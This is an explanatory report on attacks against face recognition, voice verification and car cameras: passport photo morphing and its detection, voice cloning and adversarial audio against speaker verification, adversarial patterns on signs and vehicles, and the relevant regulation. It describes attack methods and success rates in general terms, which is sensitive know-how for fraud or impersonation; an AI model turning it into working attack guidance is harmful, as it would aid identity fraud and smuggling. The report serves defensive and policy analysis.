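According to *Face Morphing Attacks* (Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues, 2019), two speakers at a biometrics conference raised the problem of two people sharing a passport photograph in 2004, and the final draft of an international standard listed it as a vulnerability in 2009. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni first demonstrated it in 2014, in *The Magic Passport*. The paper introduces the problem with a story about a man who can't use his own passport because the police want him, and who asks a good friend for help.

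Scherhag and colleagues credit the paper with the first thorough investigation of how morphs affect commercial face recognition. It used only 12 digital morphs, according to *Morphing Attack Detection* (Raja, Ferrara and colleagues, 2020). That is enough to show that the software could accept two people on one image, but far too few to estimate how often it would.

Busch and colleagues describe a measure that counts a morph as successful only if it matches everyone blended into it. A morph that scores 0.90 with one person and 0.65 with the other would fail at a threshold of 0.70, because only one of them could use the passport. Under a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 20059, testers also count how many different systems accept the morph and on how many attempts.

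### Confirmed cases and looser totals

In 2018 an activist from the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport in Berlin with a photograph that was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Vice reported that the local office approved the application and that she received an official German passport. The collective claimed that both women could "theoretically" travel the world on it, according to Machine Vision UiB, a research project at the University of Bergen. Neither account mentions a border crossing, so the case confirms the weakness at the issuing office but not how a border gate would have responded.

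The best evidence that criminals use morphing comes from Slovenia. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023) cites a September 2021 police report of more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport within 12 months. They involved Albanian citizens, Slovenian passports and a professional service that arranged travel to Canada. The police could count only the people they caught, so the true number may be higher.

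Figures for Europe as a whole are less reliable. A Science Norway article about the biometrics researcher Christoph Busch says border inspectors have discovered over 1,000 morphed passports, but doesn't break the total down by country or year. A European research project, iMARS, surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* says about half had never found a case and the others had found between one and five, so together they had found about 50 at most. Both figures could be right if a few agencies outside the survey found most of the cases, or if the larger total covers a longer period, but neither is an official count.

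According to *Facial morphing*, a 2019 white paper, German police found the first known case in 2013, in a British passport. Someone had covered the original photograph with a morph, so inspecting the passport could reveal the fraud. The paper adds that at least four European countries had reported genuine passports issued with morphs.

In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Jason Prince of Australia's Department of Home Affairs describes suspected morphs in electronic travel permit applications, which people submit by phone. He says his department can't be certain that these are morphs without knowing the original faces. The US guidance on morphs, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), nevertheless cites his presentation among detected cases. The guidance also states that nobody knows how common morphs are.

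### Finding a morph with one photograph or two

Single-image detection looks for traces of blending in the suspicious photograph, such as inconsistent skin texture or unnatural areas around the eyes. Touching up, printing or scanning the photograph can remove these traces. A passport office that receives a first application may have no other picture of the applicant to compare with the photograph.

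Differential detection compares the suspicious photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a live picture taken at the border. In the toy system, the traveller's live picture scores 0.96 against her ordinary passport picture and 0.77 against the blend. A score of 0.77 still opens the gate but is low for a genuine match. Ngan and Grother regard a score between the usual ranges for "same person" and "different people" as a possible sign of a morph. But ageing, an injury or a poor photograph can also lower the score.

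A related method, demorphing, is meant to remove the live traveller's features from the passport image and reconstruct the other person's face. If a second face appears, it may also help identify the accomplice.

In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs at a false detection rate of 1%, if trained on examples from the same morphing software. With unfamiliar software, they could catch well below 40%. The best differential detectors caught 72% to 90% across different kinds of software. Their steadier results are more useful at a border, because the officer can't know which software a criminal used.

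In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST gave an update at a European Association for Biometrics workshop. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, a leading differential detector would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. Ngan suggested first running such detectors in the background, then investigating the flagged cases.

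At that rate, an office that handles 10,000 applications a day would get about 100 false alarms daily. NIST's ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, compares detectors at a stricter setting of three false alarms per 1,000 genuine photographs, which would mean 30 a day but would also let more morphs through. Ngan and Grother suggest that an office with a low risk of fraud should choose a threshold that produces no more alarms than its staff can investigate.

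One recommendation for passport renewals is to compare the new photograph with the applicant's earlier ones and search for it in the database of past applicants. A search with an ordinary photograph should return earlier pictures of the applicant with very high similarity scores. A search with a morph of two faces may return pictures of two different people, or of only one person with unusually low scores.

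Automatic gates pose a harder problem, because a morph detector adds its own false alarms to those of the face matcher. Ngan and Grother mention making the matcher slightly less strict to compensate, though it would then accept more impostors. It would also match more morphs, so the detector would have to catch some of the extra ones. They also suggest skipping the morph check for passports from countries that take the photographs themselves.

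### How well people spot morphs

Staff can't be expected to notice a good morph. At the May 2026 workshop, David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that telling people about morphs improved the result by only 10%. People still accepted more than half of the morphs, whether that means a tenth of the errors or ten percentage points.

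Other studies found that people in relevant jobs did no better than the public. Robertson recommends choosing border staff for their natural talent at recognising unfamiliar faces. Most people are good at recognising faces they know, even in very different photographs, but much worse at matching a stranger to a picture, which is what a border officer has to do.

These results don't show how well a specialist would do after thorough training. Ngan and Grother recommend a course that the Norwegian ID Centre developed for government examiners, but they give no test results for it. In the iMARS survey, people had found most of the known cases, but this may be more because few agencies used detection software than because their staff were good at finding them.

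### Generated morphs and better matchers

Older morphing software often left visible flaws where two faces didn't line up, but generative models can avoid many of them. *StableMorph* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) reports that its generated morphs equal or exceed genuine photographs in image quality and are still highly effective at fooling face recognition. It presents the morphs as a harder test for detectors. Kiran Raja, a co-author, told the 2026 workshop that morphs from diffusion models, a type of image generator, are the hardest to detect.

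NIST has since added two diffusion-based methods to its tests. Marija Ivanovska of the University of Ljubljana described a different response, training detectors on artificial versions of the traces that morphing leaves, without making any morphs. Her team found that this helped the detectors detect unfamiliar, high-quality morphs.

*Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) argues that a sufficiently effective face matcher would resist morphs, but the evidence so far is disappointing. In Ngan's graphs, software from five leading developers became much better over seven years at recognising genuine travellers, but its vulnerability to morphs improved little, if at all.

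The way operators set thresholds may be part of the reason. If a better network gives strangers lower scores, operators could, for example, lower the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 without raising the false match rate. More genuine travellers would then pass, but so would more morphs. A halfway blend of two people whose faces have nothing in common, which only just passed at 0.70, would pass easily at 0.50.

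Annalisa Franco, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, was more optimistic at the same workshop. Her early results suggest that face recognition systems are becoming more resistant, although the attacks are improving too. The NIST comparison is stronger evidence for now because it follows several developers over seven years. Ngan hopes that morphs will become less of a problem if developers learn to make software that can distinguish twins, since it would have to detect much smaller differences between faces.

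### Taking the photograph at the office

The most effective remedy is to stop applicants from supplying their own photographs. In live enrolment, an official takes the picture when the person applies, so the applicant has no opportunity to replace it with a morph. Busch and colleagues point out that the office still has to check for masks. Ngan and Grother consider unattended photo booths and secure phone apps less trustworthy, even if these send the picture straight to the authority.

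Norway and Sweden already used live enrolment in 2019, when most EU countries still accepted a printed or digital picture from the applicant. Germany adopted a law in 2020 that, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*, requires applicants to have the photograph taken at the passport office or by a photographer who submits it digitally. The second option is more convenient, but the office has to trust the photographer and the connection. Biometric Update's *Better policy, not just innovation, will protect against biometric morph attacks* reports that speakers at a 2024 panel that included Frontex, the EU's border agency, wanted the same protection for other identity documents, because a false photograph on one of those could end up in a passport.

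New rules don't remove passports already in circulation. Busch and colleagues warned that morphs could turn up at European borders for at least ten years after an EU-wide switch to live enrolment, and for longer in passports from countries outside the EU.

Fingerprints can distinguish the two people in the meantime. Officials usually take them in person, so they are much harder to manipulate than a submitted photograph. The EU's Entry/Exit System could help with non-EU passports, because the first person to register would leave fingerprints that the second couldn't match. But it doesn't cover EU citizens, so it wouldn't have caught the people travelling on Slovenian passports.

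## Do airports recognise voices, and can a false voice pass?

Airports rarely use voice to identify passengers. *5 questions about the use of biometrics for traveler identity verification*, an overview by the biometrics vendor IDEMIA, lists fingerprint, face and iris recognition as the three technologies that border authorities, airports and airlines are adopting. Uniting Aviation's *From check-in to boarding* also mentions face and fingerprint scans.

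The National Academies' *How Advanced Is the Employment of Biometrics at Present?* says that staff doors usually require a key card and a biometric, and voice could serve as that biometric. Kiosk Marketplace's *Voice biometrics software enters testing stage* (2002) reports that Nuance, a speech software company, promoted a voice verification program for airport kiosks and for entry to secure areas. This announcement of test software doesn't show that any airport bought it. Airlines could also verify callers by voice on their phone lines, as some banks do.

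The main studies of false voices tested research models, phone services and online services, so the effect of the same attacks at an airport is hypothetical.

### The speaker, the words or a lie

Speech recognition identifies what somebody says, whoever is talking. Speaker recognition compares the voice with a stored voiceprint (the template described earlier) without interpreting the words. Markowitz explains in *Voice Biometrics* (2000) that people confuse the two, and that some organisations have used speech recognition for security as a result. This is no better than a weak password, because anyone who knows the right words can get in. A kiosk that answers spoken questions about flights needs only speech recognition, so an impostor gains nothing by copying a voice there.

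Lie detection is a third task. AVATAR, a kiosk developed at the University of Arizona, questioned travellers through an animated figure on a screen while sensors recorded their voice, eyes and body movements. Its software analysed the recordings for signs of deception, and researchers tried it at Bucharest airport in 2013. The EU-funded project iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019, also used an animated border guard, but it analysed small movements of the face rather than the voice. Whether such signs reliably reveal a lie is disputed. Detecting stress in a voice is also different from detecting a false identity, because an impostor could answer calmly and an honest traveller could be nervous.

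### Voice gates at the US land border

The United States did use voices to identify travellers in the 1990s, at land borders. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, immigration officials began testing combined voice and face recognition in 1995 at Otay Mesa, on the Mexican border near San Diego. They wanted registered drivers to pass through a special lane without stopping. Rome Laboratory (1997), in the US, built a hand-held unit that sent the driver's voice by infrared from a moving car to a roadside computer. The laboratory called the first trial a success but gave no error rates. It planned to lend 25 to 50 units to frequent travellers for about a month.

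The gate at Scobey, Montana, went further and let people cross from Canada after hours with no officer present. The Los Angeles Times article *Border Crossing Made Easy* reported that only carefully screened residents could use it. They entered a personal code at a kiosk and spoke a prearranged phrase into a telephone receiver, and the gate opened if the voice matched the stored one. An impostor would have needed the code, the phrase and a matching voice.

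BRG repeats a Canadian claim of 95% accuracy in recognising enrolled speakers. That figure doesn't distinguish between residents wrongly rejected and strangers wrongly admitted. A rejected resident could repeat the phrase, but if the system had a 5% chance of admitting a stranger, much of the security would have depended on the code.

Accounts differ on how the experiment ended. BRG says the authorities shut down the voice systems after the attacks of September 2001. MDWiki's *Scobey–Coronach Border Crossing* says remote video replaced the voice system in 1998, and that the video system closed after the attacks. Markowitz still listed Scobey as a voice application in September 2000, which fits BRG's account better, although her list may have been out of date.

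Success at Scobey would have been weak evidence that voice recognition could work at airports. Fewer than 20 vehicles a day crossed there in 2015, whereas US officials made almost 70 million inspections of air travellers in the 2002 fiscal year, or about 190,000 a day. *Border Security* (Kingsbury, 2003) gives the latter figure. It is testimony for the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office had judged fingerprints, faces, irises and hand shape suitable for border control, but not voices. Speaker recognition worked poorly in noisy places, and voices did not seem distinctive enough to pick one person out of a large database. The automated lanes for trusted travellers at seven US and two Canadian airports measured hands instead.

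A result from *Who is Real Bob?*, an attack study discussed below, illustrates the second objection. The study tested a commercial Chinese system that wrongly accepted 0.15% of impostors. If the comparisons were independent, a stranger checked against a gallery of 300 passengers at that rate would match at least one of them 36% of the time (1 − 0.9985³⁰⁰), compared with about 0.03% for the face system in the earlier example.

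Passports don't contain voice recordings, so an airport would have to enrol each traveller before verifying them by voice. IDEMIA says a similar gap has hindered the spread of iris recognition, because passports and government databases generally don't include iris data.

### Replaying a recording

The simplest attack is to play back a recording of the real person. The attacker needs a good recording of the right words but no knowledge of the model. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) dates the first documented case to the 1990s, when researchers got past early systems this way.

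Markowitz thought in 2000 that recordings would rarely fool a good commercial product. A microphone held at the mouth picks up a voice differently from one even a foot away, and many products checked for distortion or for an exact repeat of an earlier sample. For high-risk uses, she described systems that prompt the speaker to repeat randomly chosen words or numbers. If the prompt is a random four-digit number, a recording of one such number has a one in 10,000 chance of matching it.

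Two decades later, researchers were less confident about fixed phrases. In *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, Kassis and Hengartner (2021) did not test systems that use them because they considered those systems vulnerable to replayed recordings. They focused on random prompts and free speech, where an attacker must be able to produce any sentence in the victim's voice.

### Cloning a voice

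Voice cloning software learns from recordings of the victim and then produces new sentences in the same voice. Asking the speaker to repeat a random phrase no longer helps much, since the clone can repeat it too. Many services therefore add a spoofing detector, the voice equivalent of presentation attack detection, which looks for traces of computer-generated speech.

Kassis and Hengartner, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested whether an attacker could pass both the speaker check and the detector. They assumed the attacker had about 15 minutes of the victim's recorded speech and no access to the target's internals. Their method used surrogate models to compute small changes to cloned speech, so that the detector would classify it as human while the voice still matched the victim's. The words also had to remain correct, and the altered speech had to sound like the victim to a person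 who might review the call.

This combines two kinds of attack, since the clone imitates a real voice and the computed changes make it an adversarial example. The best black-box success rate was 93.57%. The researchers tested detectors from the leading entries in a 2019 competition, so the figure applies to an older generation of research models.

They published a later version of the work in 2023. IT Brew (2023) reports that it covered five well-known systems, including Amazon Connect Voice ID, a commercial service for call centres. According to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, the attack worked against Amazon's system 10% of the time in a single four-second attempt, and over 40% of the time in less than 30 seconds. Its success rate reached 99% after six attempts against some of the less sophisticated systems.

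These rates depend heavily on how many attempts the service allows. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, six attempts would succeed 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶), which fits the figures for Amazon. By the same calculation, a service with a 99% rate after six attempts would cut the attacker's chance to about 54% if it blocked the account after the first failure, which is still far too high.

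Journalists showed in early 2023 that simpler clones could work on services in use. A Vice reporter used an artificial copy of his voice to get into his own Lloyds Bank account by phone, and a Guardian Australia reporter did the same with his account at Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency. Each also had to supply a personal detail or customer number. Both used recordings of themselves and tested only their own accounts, so the cases show that those services could accept a clone, but not how often they would.

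*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that voice clones made from very little recorded speech still easily get past commercial speaker verification.

### Adding a computed sound

An attacker can also add a faint computed sound to someone else's ordinary speech so that the software identifies the speaker as the victim, while people still hear the original speaker. The principle is the same as for altering the pixels in a picture. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) calls its version FakeBob. The attack needs no recording of the victim, but it does need many responses from the target system, or a similar system to use in its place.

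The main tests used two types of freely available speaker model, each with five enrolled people, and the software had to identify the speaker as one of the five or reject them. When the researchers submitted the altered recordings as digital files, 99% passed as the intended person. However, the targets were weak, because they accepted 8% to 11% of ordinary impostors. Every attack also succeeded against a commercial Chinese platform with far lower error rates, but the attacks needed about 2,500 queries on average.

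The researchers then played the sounds through a loudspeaker in a quiet room. Against the more reliable of the two models, every attack worked from up to one metre away. The success rate fell to 70% at two metres, 40% at four and 10% at eight. They also added background noise at one metre, with the voices averaging 65 decibels.

| Background | Attacks accepted as the intended person | Genuine speakers rejected |
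|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 100% | 0% |
| Restaurant noise, 60 decibels | 50% | 20% |
| Bus noise, 60 decibels | 50% | 25% |
| White noise, 65 decibels | 20% | 40% |
| White noise, 75 decibels | 2% | 97% |

Noise weakens the attack, but it also stops the system from recognising people it should accept. The loudest noise blocked nearly every attack, but only by making the system useless. With noise at the level of a busy restaurant, half the attacks still worked, and the system failed to recognise one genuine speaker in five. This supports the American auditors' objection to using voice recognition at noisy borders, though newer speaker models may handle noise better.

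*Who is Real Bob?* also tested Microsoft Azure, a commercial service that reported only its decision and a rough confidence level. Of 100 altered recordings designed using a surrogate model, 26 passed as the intended person when sent over the internet. The researchers then played those 26 through the air, and 70% still passed, so about 18% of the original recordings passed both tests.

Azure's fixed-phrase service was harder to fool. It rejected 190 of 200 altered recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. The study reports this as a 10% success rate, which leaves out the rejected recordings. Across all 200 attempts, the rate was 0.5%. Rejecting noisy recordings is a crude defence that would cause trouble for honest travellers in a crowded hall.

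When listeners heard recordings with added sound that worked when played through the air, 84.8% noticed noise, compared with 10.7% for ordinary recordings. The changes had to be larger to work outside a digital file, as with the printed patterns on road signs.

### Changing the speaker's own voice

Spoofing detectors usually look for traces of a computer or loudspeaker. Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2022), in *Tubes Among Us*, avoided both by having people speak through a tube. The throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, which helps make each voice distinctive, and a tube filters the voice further in the same way. The researchers calculated how a tube would shift a speaker's voiceprint, then tested the effect with live speech.

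The 14 participants each read 50 sentences. For each person, the researchers predicted which enrolled speakers the software would mistake them for, then tested those predictions with a real tube. On average, 61.61% came true, with a range from about 35% to 78% between participants. This percentage counts only identities already predicted to be reachable, so it isn't the chance of impersonating a victim chosen in advance. With a single tube, a participant could reach 163 identities on average. Few of the successful attacks impersonated someone of the other sex.

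Participants who tried to imitate a target's voice without using a tube succeeded only 6.2% of the time. Kassis and Hengartner explain that mimics exaggerate what people notice, such as accent and pitch, more than the finer features that software measures.

The task also favoured the attacker, because the software had to choose one of its enrolled speakers even when it was unsure. At a checkpoint, the voice would have to reach a threshold against one claimed identity. Successful attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.43 with the victim's voice, compared with 0.07 or 0.08 with other people's. The attacks had clearly made the voices more like the victim's, but whether they would pass depends on the threshold. Ahmed and colleagues found that the software was less confident about altered voices and suggested rejecting uncertain results.

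### Can software detect a false voice?

Ahmed and colleagues tested five spoofing detectors against the tube attack, setting each to accept every recording made without a tube. The best still accepted about 77% of the tube recordings as live speech. After retraining on examples of the attack, it accepted 19%. When the researchers left the three tubes from the live test out of the training data, it accepted 22%, but another detector's acceptance rate rose from 34% to 68%. Retraining therefore helped the first detector against similar attacks, but the second had mostly learned to recognise particular tubes.

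Hong and colleagues found in 2026 that detectors for cloned speech didn't reliably recognise speech from cloning methods missing from their training data. Morph detectors similarly did much worse with unfamiliar software. A detector's good score on known fakes is therefore weak evidence that it will catch speech from newer cloning programs.

Researchers compare detectors in a series of public competitions called ASVspoof. The 2024 edition, ASVspoof 5, used recordings of many more speakers in more varied conditions than earlier editions, and included adversarial attacks for the first time. Entrants improved substantially on the organisers' reference detectors. The competitions test detectors on recordings, not as part of a whole service with retry limits, other checks and staff.

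Because detection is uncertain, a service can require something besides the voice. Urs Hengartner, co-author of the Waterloo study, recommends additional or stronger checks for companies that rely on voice alone. NIST's digital identity guidelines, which cover access to online services, accept a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered device. A cloned voice would then be of little use without the device.

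### At a staffed checkpoint

Attackers at a checkpoint would lose several advantages they had in these studies. Kassis and Hengartner assumed that the attacker could feed sound directly into a banking app or phone call without using a microphone. At an airport, the sound would have to travel through a noisy hall to a microphone chosen by the airport. The attacker would also have to hold up a phone, or speak through a tube, in front of an officer. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that being seen would limit their attack. The success rate after six attempts would not apply if an officer intervened after the first failure.

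An officer would be more likely to catch a false voice by seeing that it comes from a phone than by listening to it. In the listening test for *Who is Real Bob?*, people judged two ordinary recordings of the same stranger to be the same speaker only 53.7% of the time. An officer who has never met the traveller can't tell by ear that a convincing voice belongs to someone else.

An unattended voice gate like the one at Scobey would lack this protection. On an airline's phone line, the attacker could also choose the equipment and the room. Cloning would be the best attack on such a line because the clone can answer an employee's questions in the victim's voice. By contrast, FakeBob leaves the original speaker's voice audible, and many listeners found the tube recordings unnatural.

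## Would criminals use these attacks, and what harm would follow?

A criminal might attack a car's cameras to cause a crash, to stop the car and rob its passengers, or to extort money from its operator. At an airport, a criminal might try to travel as somebody else or avoid a watchlist. No public report confirms that anyone has committed one of these crimes with a computed pattern, and simpler methods exist for each.

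| Aim | Attack on a camera | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a crash | Hiding a stop sign from the car | Removing the sign |
| Stopping a car to rob it | Making the car detect something that isn't there | Blocking the road |
| Extortion | Threatening to disrupt a fleet with false signs | Threatening to block or damage the cars |
| Travelling as somebody else | Wearing a mask or a computed pattern | Borrowing a lookalike's genuine passport |
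| Avoiding a watchlist | Wearing patterned glasses or clothing | Using another identity, or staying away from the camera |

### Crashes, robberies and extortion

Removing a stop sign affects human drivers and every make of car. A computed pattern is much less dependable, as the roof tests showed. Ismail points out that a car that misses the sign may still detect crossing traffic and brake.

People can still read a sign with the pattern on it, so nobody reports it missing, and a crash might look like the car's own error. That could appeal to a saboteur who wants to damage a particular company, but no such case is known.

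Robbers can stop a driverless taxi by standing in its way, so they don't need to fool it. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (Griffith) describes how a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo taxi for about six minutes in January 2026 and threatened to kill the three passengers. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby. In May, two men smashed the windscreen of another Waymo, and the passenger in the front seat was trapped for about ten minutes, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026).

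The incident closest to a robbery took place in Los Angeles. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that five people on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo, tried its doors and demanded that the passenger open up. He refused, and later said he had felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and told him to hand over his wallet.

In all three cases the car stopped because real people were close to it, so a more accurate camera would not have helped. Changing the rule that cars stop for people would be risky, because a car that drives off when somebody threatens its passengers could hit a harmless pedestrian it mistook for an attacker. The French article *Dilemme conceptuel* cites company data showing that the cars have about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and it calls stopping for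 people central to that record.

Protesters have used the same caution to stop empty cars. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets (Stumpf, 2023, *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*). Waymo called this vandalism and said the group misunderstood how its cars work. In 2024, a man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car with passengers inside, which effectively disabled it. He interfered with a camera but did not use a computed pattern.

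A man in Denver boxed Waymo taxis in with cones and threw eggs at them about 30 times. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* puts the total cost to Waymo at about $2,000. Jalopnik suspects a business motive because the man's car belonged to a fleet that leases vehicles to Lyft drivers. The police have not named him, and nobody has reported a demand for money.

An extortionist would need to threaten much larger losses. He would also have to prove that he could repeat the attack, and each demonstration would give the company a chance to study the pattern and update its cars. The company couldn't as easily update its cars to ignore traffic cones, because a car has to respect real ones at roadworks.

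Other crimes have involved robotaxis without any attack on their perception. The Los Angeles Times article *After man tries to drive off in a Waymo* (2025) reports that, according to Waymo, only a "handful" of people had tried to take over a car in more than five million rides. Paul's *Police can't find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo* describes a thief who used the taxi to get away.

### The passenger in the silicone mask

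On 29 October 2010, a young Chinese man boarded an Air Canada flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver disguised as an elderly white man, with a silicone mask over his head and neck. He took the mask off in the toilet during the flight. Border officers met him in Vancouver, where he asked for asylum.

The mask only had to fool the airline's staff, not passport control. A Hong Kong official quoted by the Taipei Times (2010) said the man had probably shown his own travel documents and a genuine boarding pass at passport control, then swapped papers with a collaborator in the transit lounge. CityNews' *Young man boards Air Canada flight wearing disguise* (2010) reports that the airline's staff noticed his young-looking hands but didn't ask for photo identification at the gate. He showed them a boarding pass and a loyalty card.

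The case therefore confirms that a mask can fool people at an airport, but it provides little evidence that one can fool face recognition. The mask was an ordinary costume mask sold to the public, and it had not been made to look like the man whose boarding pass the passenger carried. A face gate that compared the passenger with that man's passport photograph would probably have rejected him.

Help from airport staff may have mattered more than the mask. CTV News cites a Hong Kong newspaper report that police arrested eight people, including one current and two former airport employees. Their syndicate had allegedly helped ten people cross borders illegally and charged each about 45,000 Canadian dollars. A court later jailed a member of the ground staff for three years for his part.

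Smugglers had managed without such masks before. Arab News mentions earlier impostors who only tried to match another person's hair, clothing and height. One syndicate used swapped boarding passes and forged passports to get people into the United States, according to *Seven jailed for human smuggling with boarding pass swap* (2001), a notice from ICAC, Hong Kong's anti-corruption agency. In another case, the travellers exchanged a boarding pass in an airport toilet (Chen, *Hong Kong court jails 3 over scheme to fly mainlander to Australia*).

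These swaps work when nobody checks that the passenger is the person named on the boarding pass. Face recognition at boarding makes that check, so smugglers need another method. They might look for a passport holder who resembles the client, or obtain a passport with a morphed photograph, as the group behind the Slovenian cases did.

If the system checks the name in the passport, a person on a watchlist can avoid a match by using someone else's passport, but patterned glasses wouldn't help. Patterns are more useful against cameras that search for people or cars as they go past.

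### A patterned car and a roadside camera

Flock, an American company, sells roadside cameras that read number plates and can also identify a vehicle by its make, colour, damage and other visible details. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen tested a computed pattern on one of these cameras at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. He covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a wrap bearing the pattern and drove it past the camera.

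Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell* reports the hacker's claim that the camera recorded the Toyota but the software did not classify it as a car. A police officer could still watch the footage, but a search for cars might not find it.

This test is unusual because an individual ran it on a product in use, but the evidence is weak. Carscoops notes that it was a single test and that the YouTube channel that presented the car had not yet released its video. Carscoops also doesn't mention a comparison run with an ordinary Yaris, so we can't tell whether the camera would have classified one correctly from the same position.

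Swearingen says he ran about 31 million tests before wrapping the car. That is too many to run by driving past a camera, so he must have developed the pattern in software and relied on it to work on the real car. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested, but that a pattern that beats one model often fails on several others. He is now looking for one that works on many models at once.

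The project is meant to protect people's privacy, and Swearingen demonstrated it openly. A criminal could use the same wrap, but a brightly patterned car is easy for witnesses to remember. Stolen number plates would attract less attention, though they would not hide the car's make and colour from the camera. Some opponents of the cameras damage them instead, which Flock's head, Garrett Langley, calls a felony in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026).

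### Why the lack of reports proves little

Police may not recognise an adversarial pattern. Stickers on a stop sign look like graffiti, and the car's log would only show a missed sign, which also happens without an attack. At an airport, a successful impostor leaves a record of a normal match.

Companies may also erase or withhold the evidence. By the time investigators applied for a search warrant in the case of the thief who fled in a Waymo, the company had erased the interior footage. Barmann reports that the passenger attacked in May 2026 asked Waymo for its video and that the company refused. An investigator who doesn't suspect an attack on the camera has even less reason to ask for recordings before they are erased.

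A lack of reports is better evidence against widespread criminal use of computed patterns than against a few isolated cases. If there had been ten such crimes, and each had a 5% chance (a guess) of being recognised and reported, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 such crimes, it would be about 0.6%.

Court records are biased too, since they include only the criminals who were caught. Smugglers in these records often used simple methods, but an unknown number of others may have used better ones and got away with it.

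### One junction, a fleet and a gap at the border

An altered stop sign endangers the people at one junction until somebody replaces it, but a single crash can kill several people. If a fleet of cars shares one model, a pattern that fools one car may fool all of them under similar conditions.

Ordinary failures have already stopped many self-driving cars at once. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a "system malfunction" that halted more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis. Police reported no injuries, but some passengers were stuck in the middle lane of an elevated road with traffic passing on both sides. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, 1,593 Waymo vehicles stood still for at least two minutes, and people had to move 64 of them by hand.

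A single poster could not disrupt a whole fleet, because it affects only the cars that pass it. Attackers would have to put up copies in many places, and each copy would add to the risk of getting caught. A shared model also makes repair easier, since the company can send every car the same update. Cars can also share warnings. Mobileye told Ismail that its system gives a new sign less weight if other vehicles ignore it. This should help against false signs, although the supplier's description is not a test result.

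One false traveller usually does limited harm, though a dangerous person who avoids a watchlist could do a great deal. The larger problem is that others can exploit the same weakness. A successful entry leaves no altered sign or wrecked car for investigators to find, so a smuggling group can sell the method to one client after another, as happened with the morphed Slovenian passports.

A simple formula shows why this matters:

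expected harm = number of uses × chance of success per use × harm per success

All the figures in the table are invented for illustration. A crash counts as 100 units of harm and an illegal entry as 5. The number of uses is how many times an attack is used before somebody discovers and stops it. For the sign, "success" means that an altered sign leads to a crash.

| Attack | Uses | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
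|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign at one junction | 1 | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| One false traveller | 1 | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| Altered signs at ten junctions | 10 | 2% | 100 | 20 |
| A border gap used by 100 travellers | 100 | 20% | 5 | 100 |

The altered sign ranks higher than the border gap if each attack happens once. The order reverses once people reuse the gap, because more of them can do so before anybody notices. The two would rank equally if attackers managed to alter 50 signs.

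The ranking also depends on how we value the harm. If a crash counted as 1,000 units, the signs at ten junctions would score 200 and again rank above the border gap. The calculation assumes that someone tries each attack. Smugglers have paying clients, while few people gain anything from a crash at a random junction, so multiplying each score by the chance of an attempt would probably favour the border gap further.

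### Who has to act

Carmakers have the most direct duty under UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU, Japan and other countries apply. They must have a system for managing cybersecurity risks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and keep monitoring for attacks after the sale. The EU has required this for all new cars since July 2024.

The regulation's list of threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet used on a gearbox sensor, and it sets no pass mark for altered road signs. A carmaker could satisfy the rules with a sound risk assessment and still sell a car that some stickers can fool.

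Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attacks and mentions adversarial examples by name. But it doesn't apply directly to cars, which remain under the EU's vehicle approval laws. The Commission only has to take such requirements into account when it writes new rules under them.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes identifying people at borders but leaves out systems that only verify a claimed identity. Article 15 is therefore more likely to cover an airport system that searches a gallery of faces for a match than a gate that compares a traveller with their passport, even though a mask could fool either.

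The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include border control, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The United States does not apply Regulation 155. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, no federal safety standard requires a test with altered signs, and the road safety agency's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The agency can act when a defect becomes apparent, but that is usually after something has gone wrong. Waymo, for example, recalled its software after one of its cars entered a flooded road. The government can act earlier at airports because TSA and CBP choose the equipment and can demand tests before they buy it.

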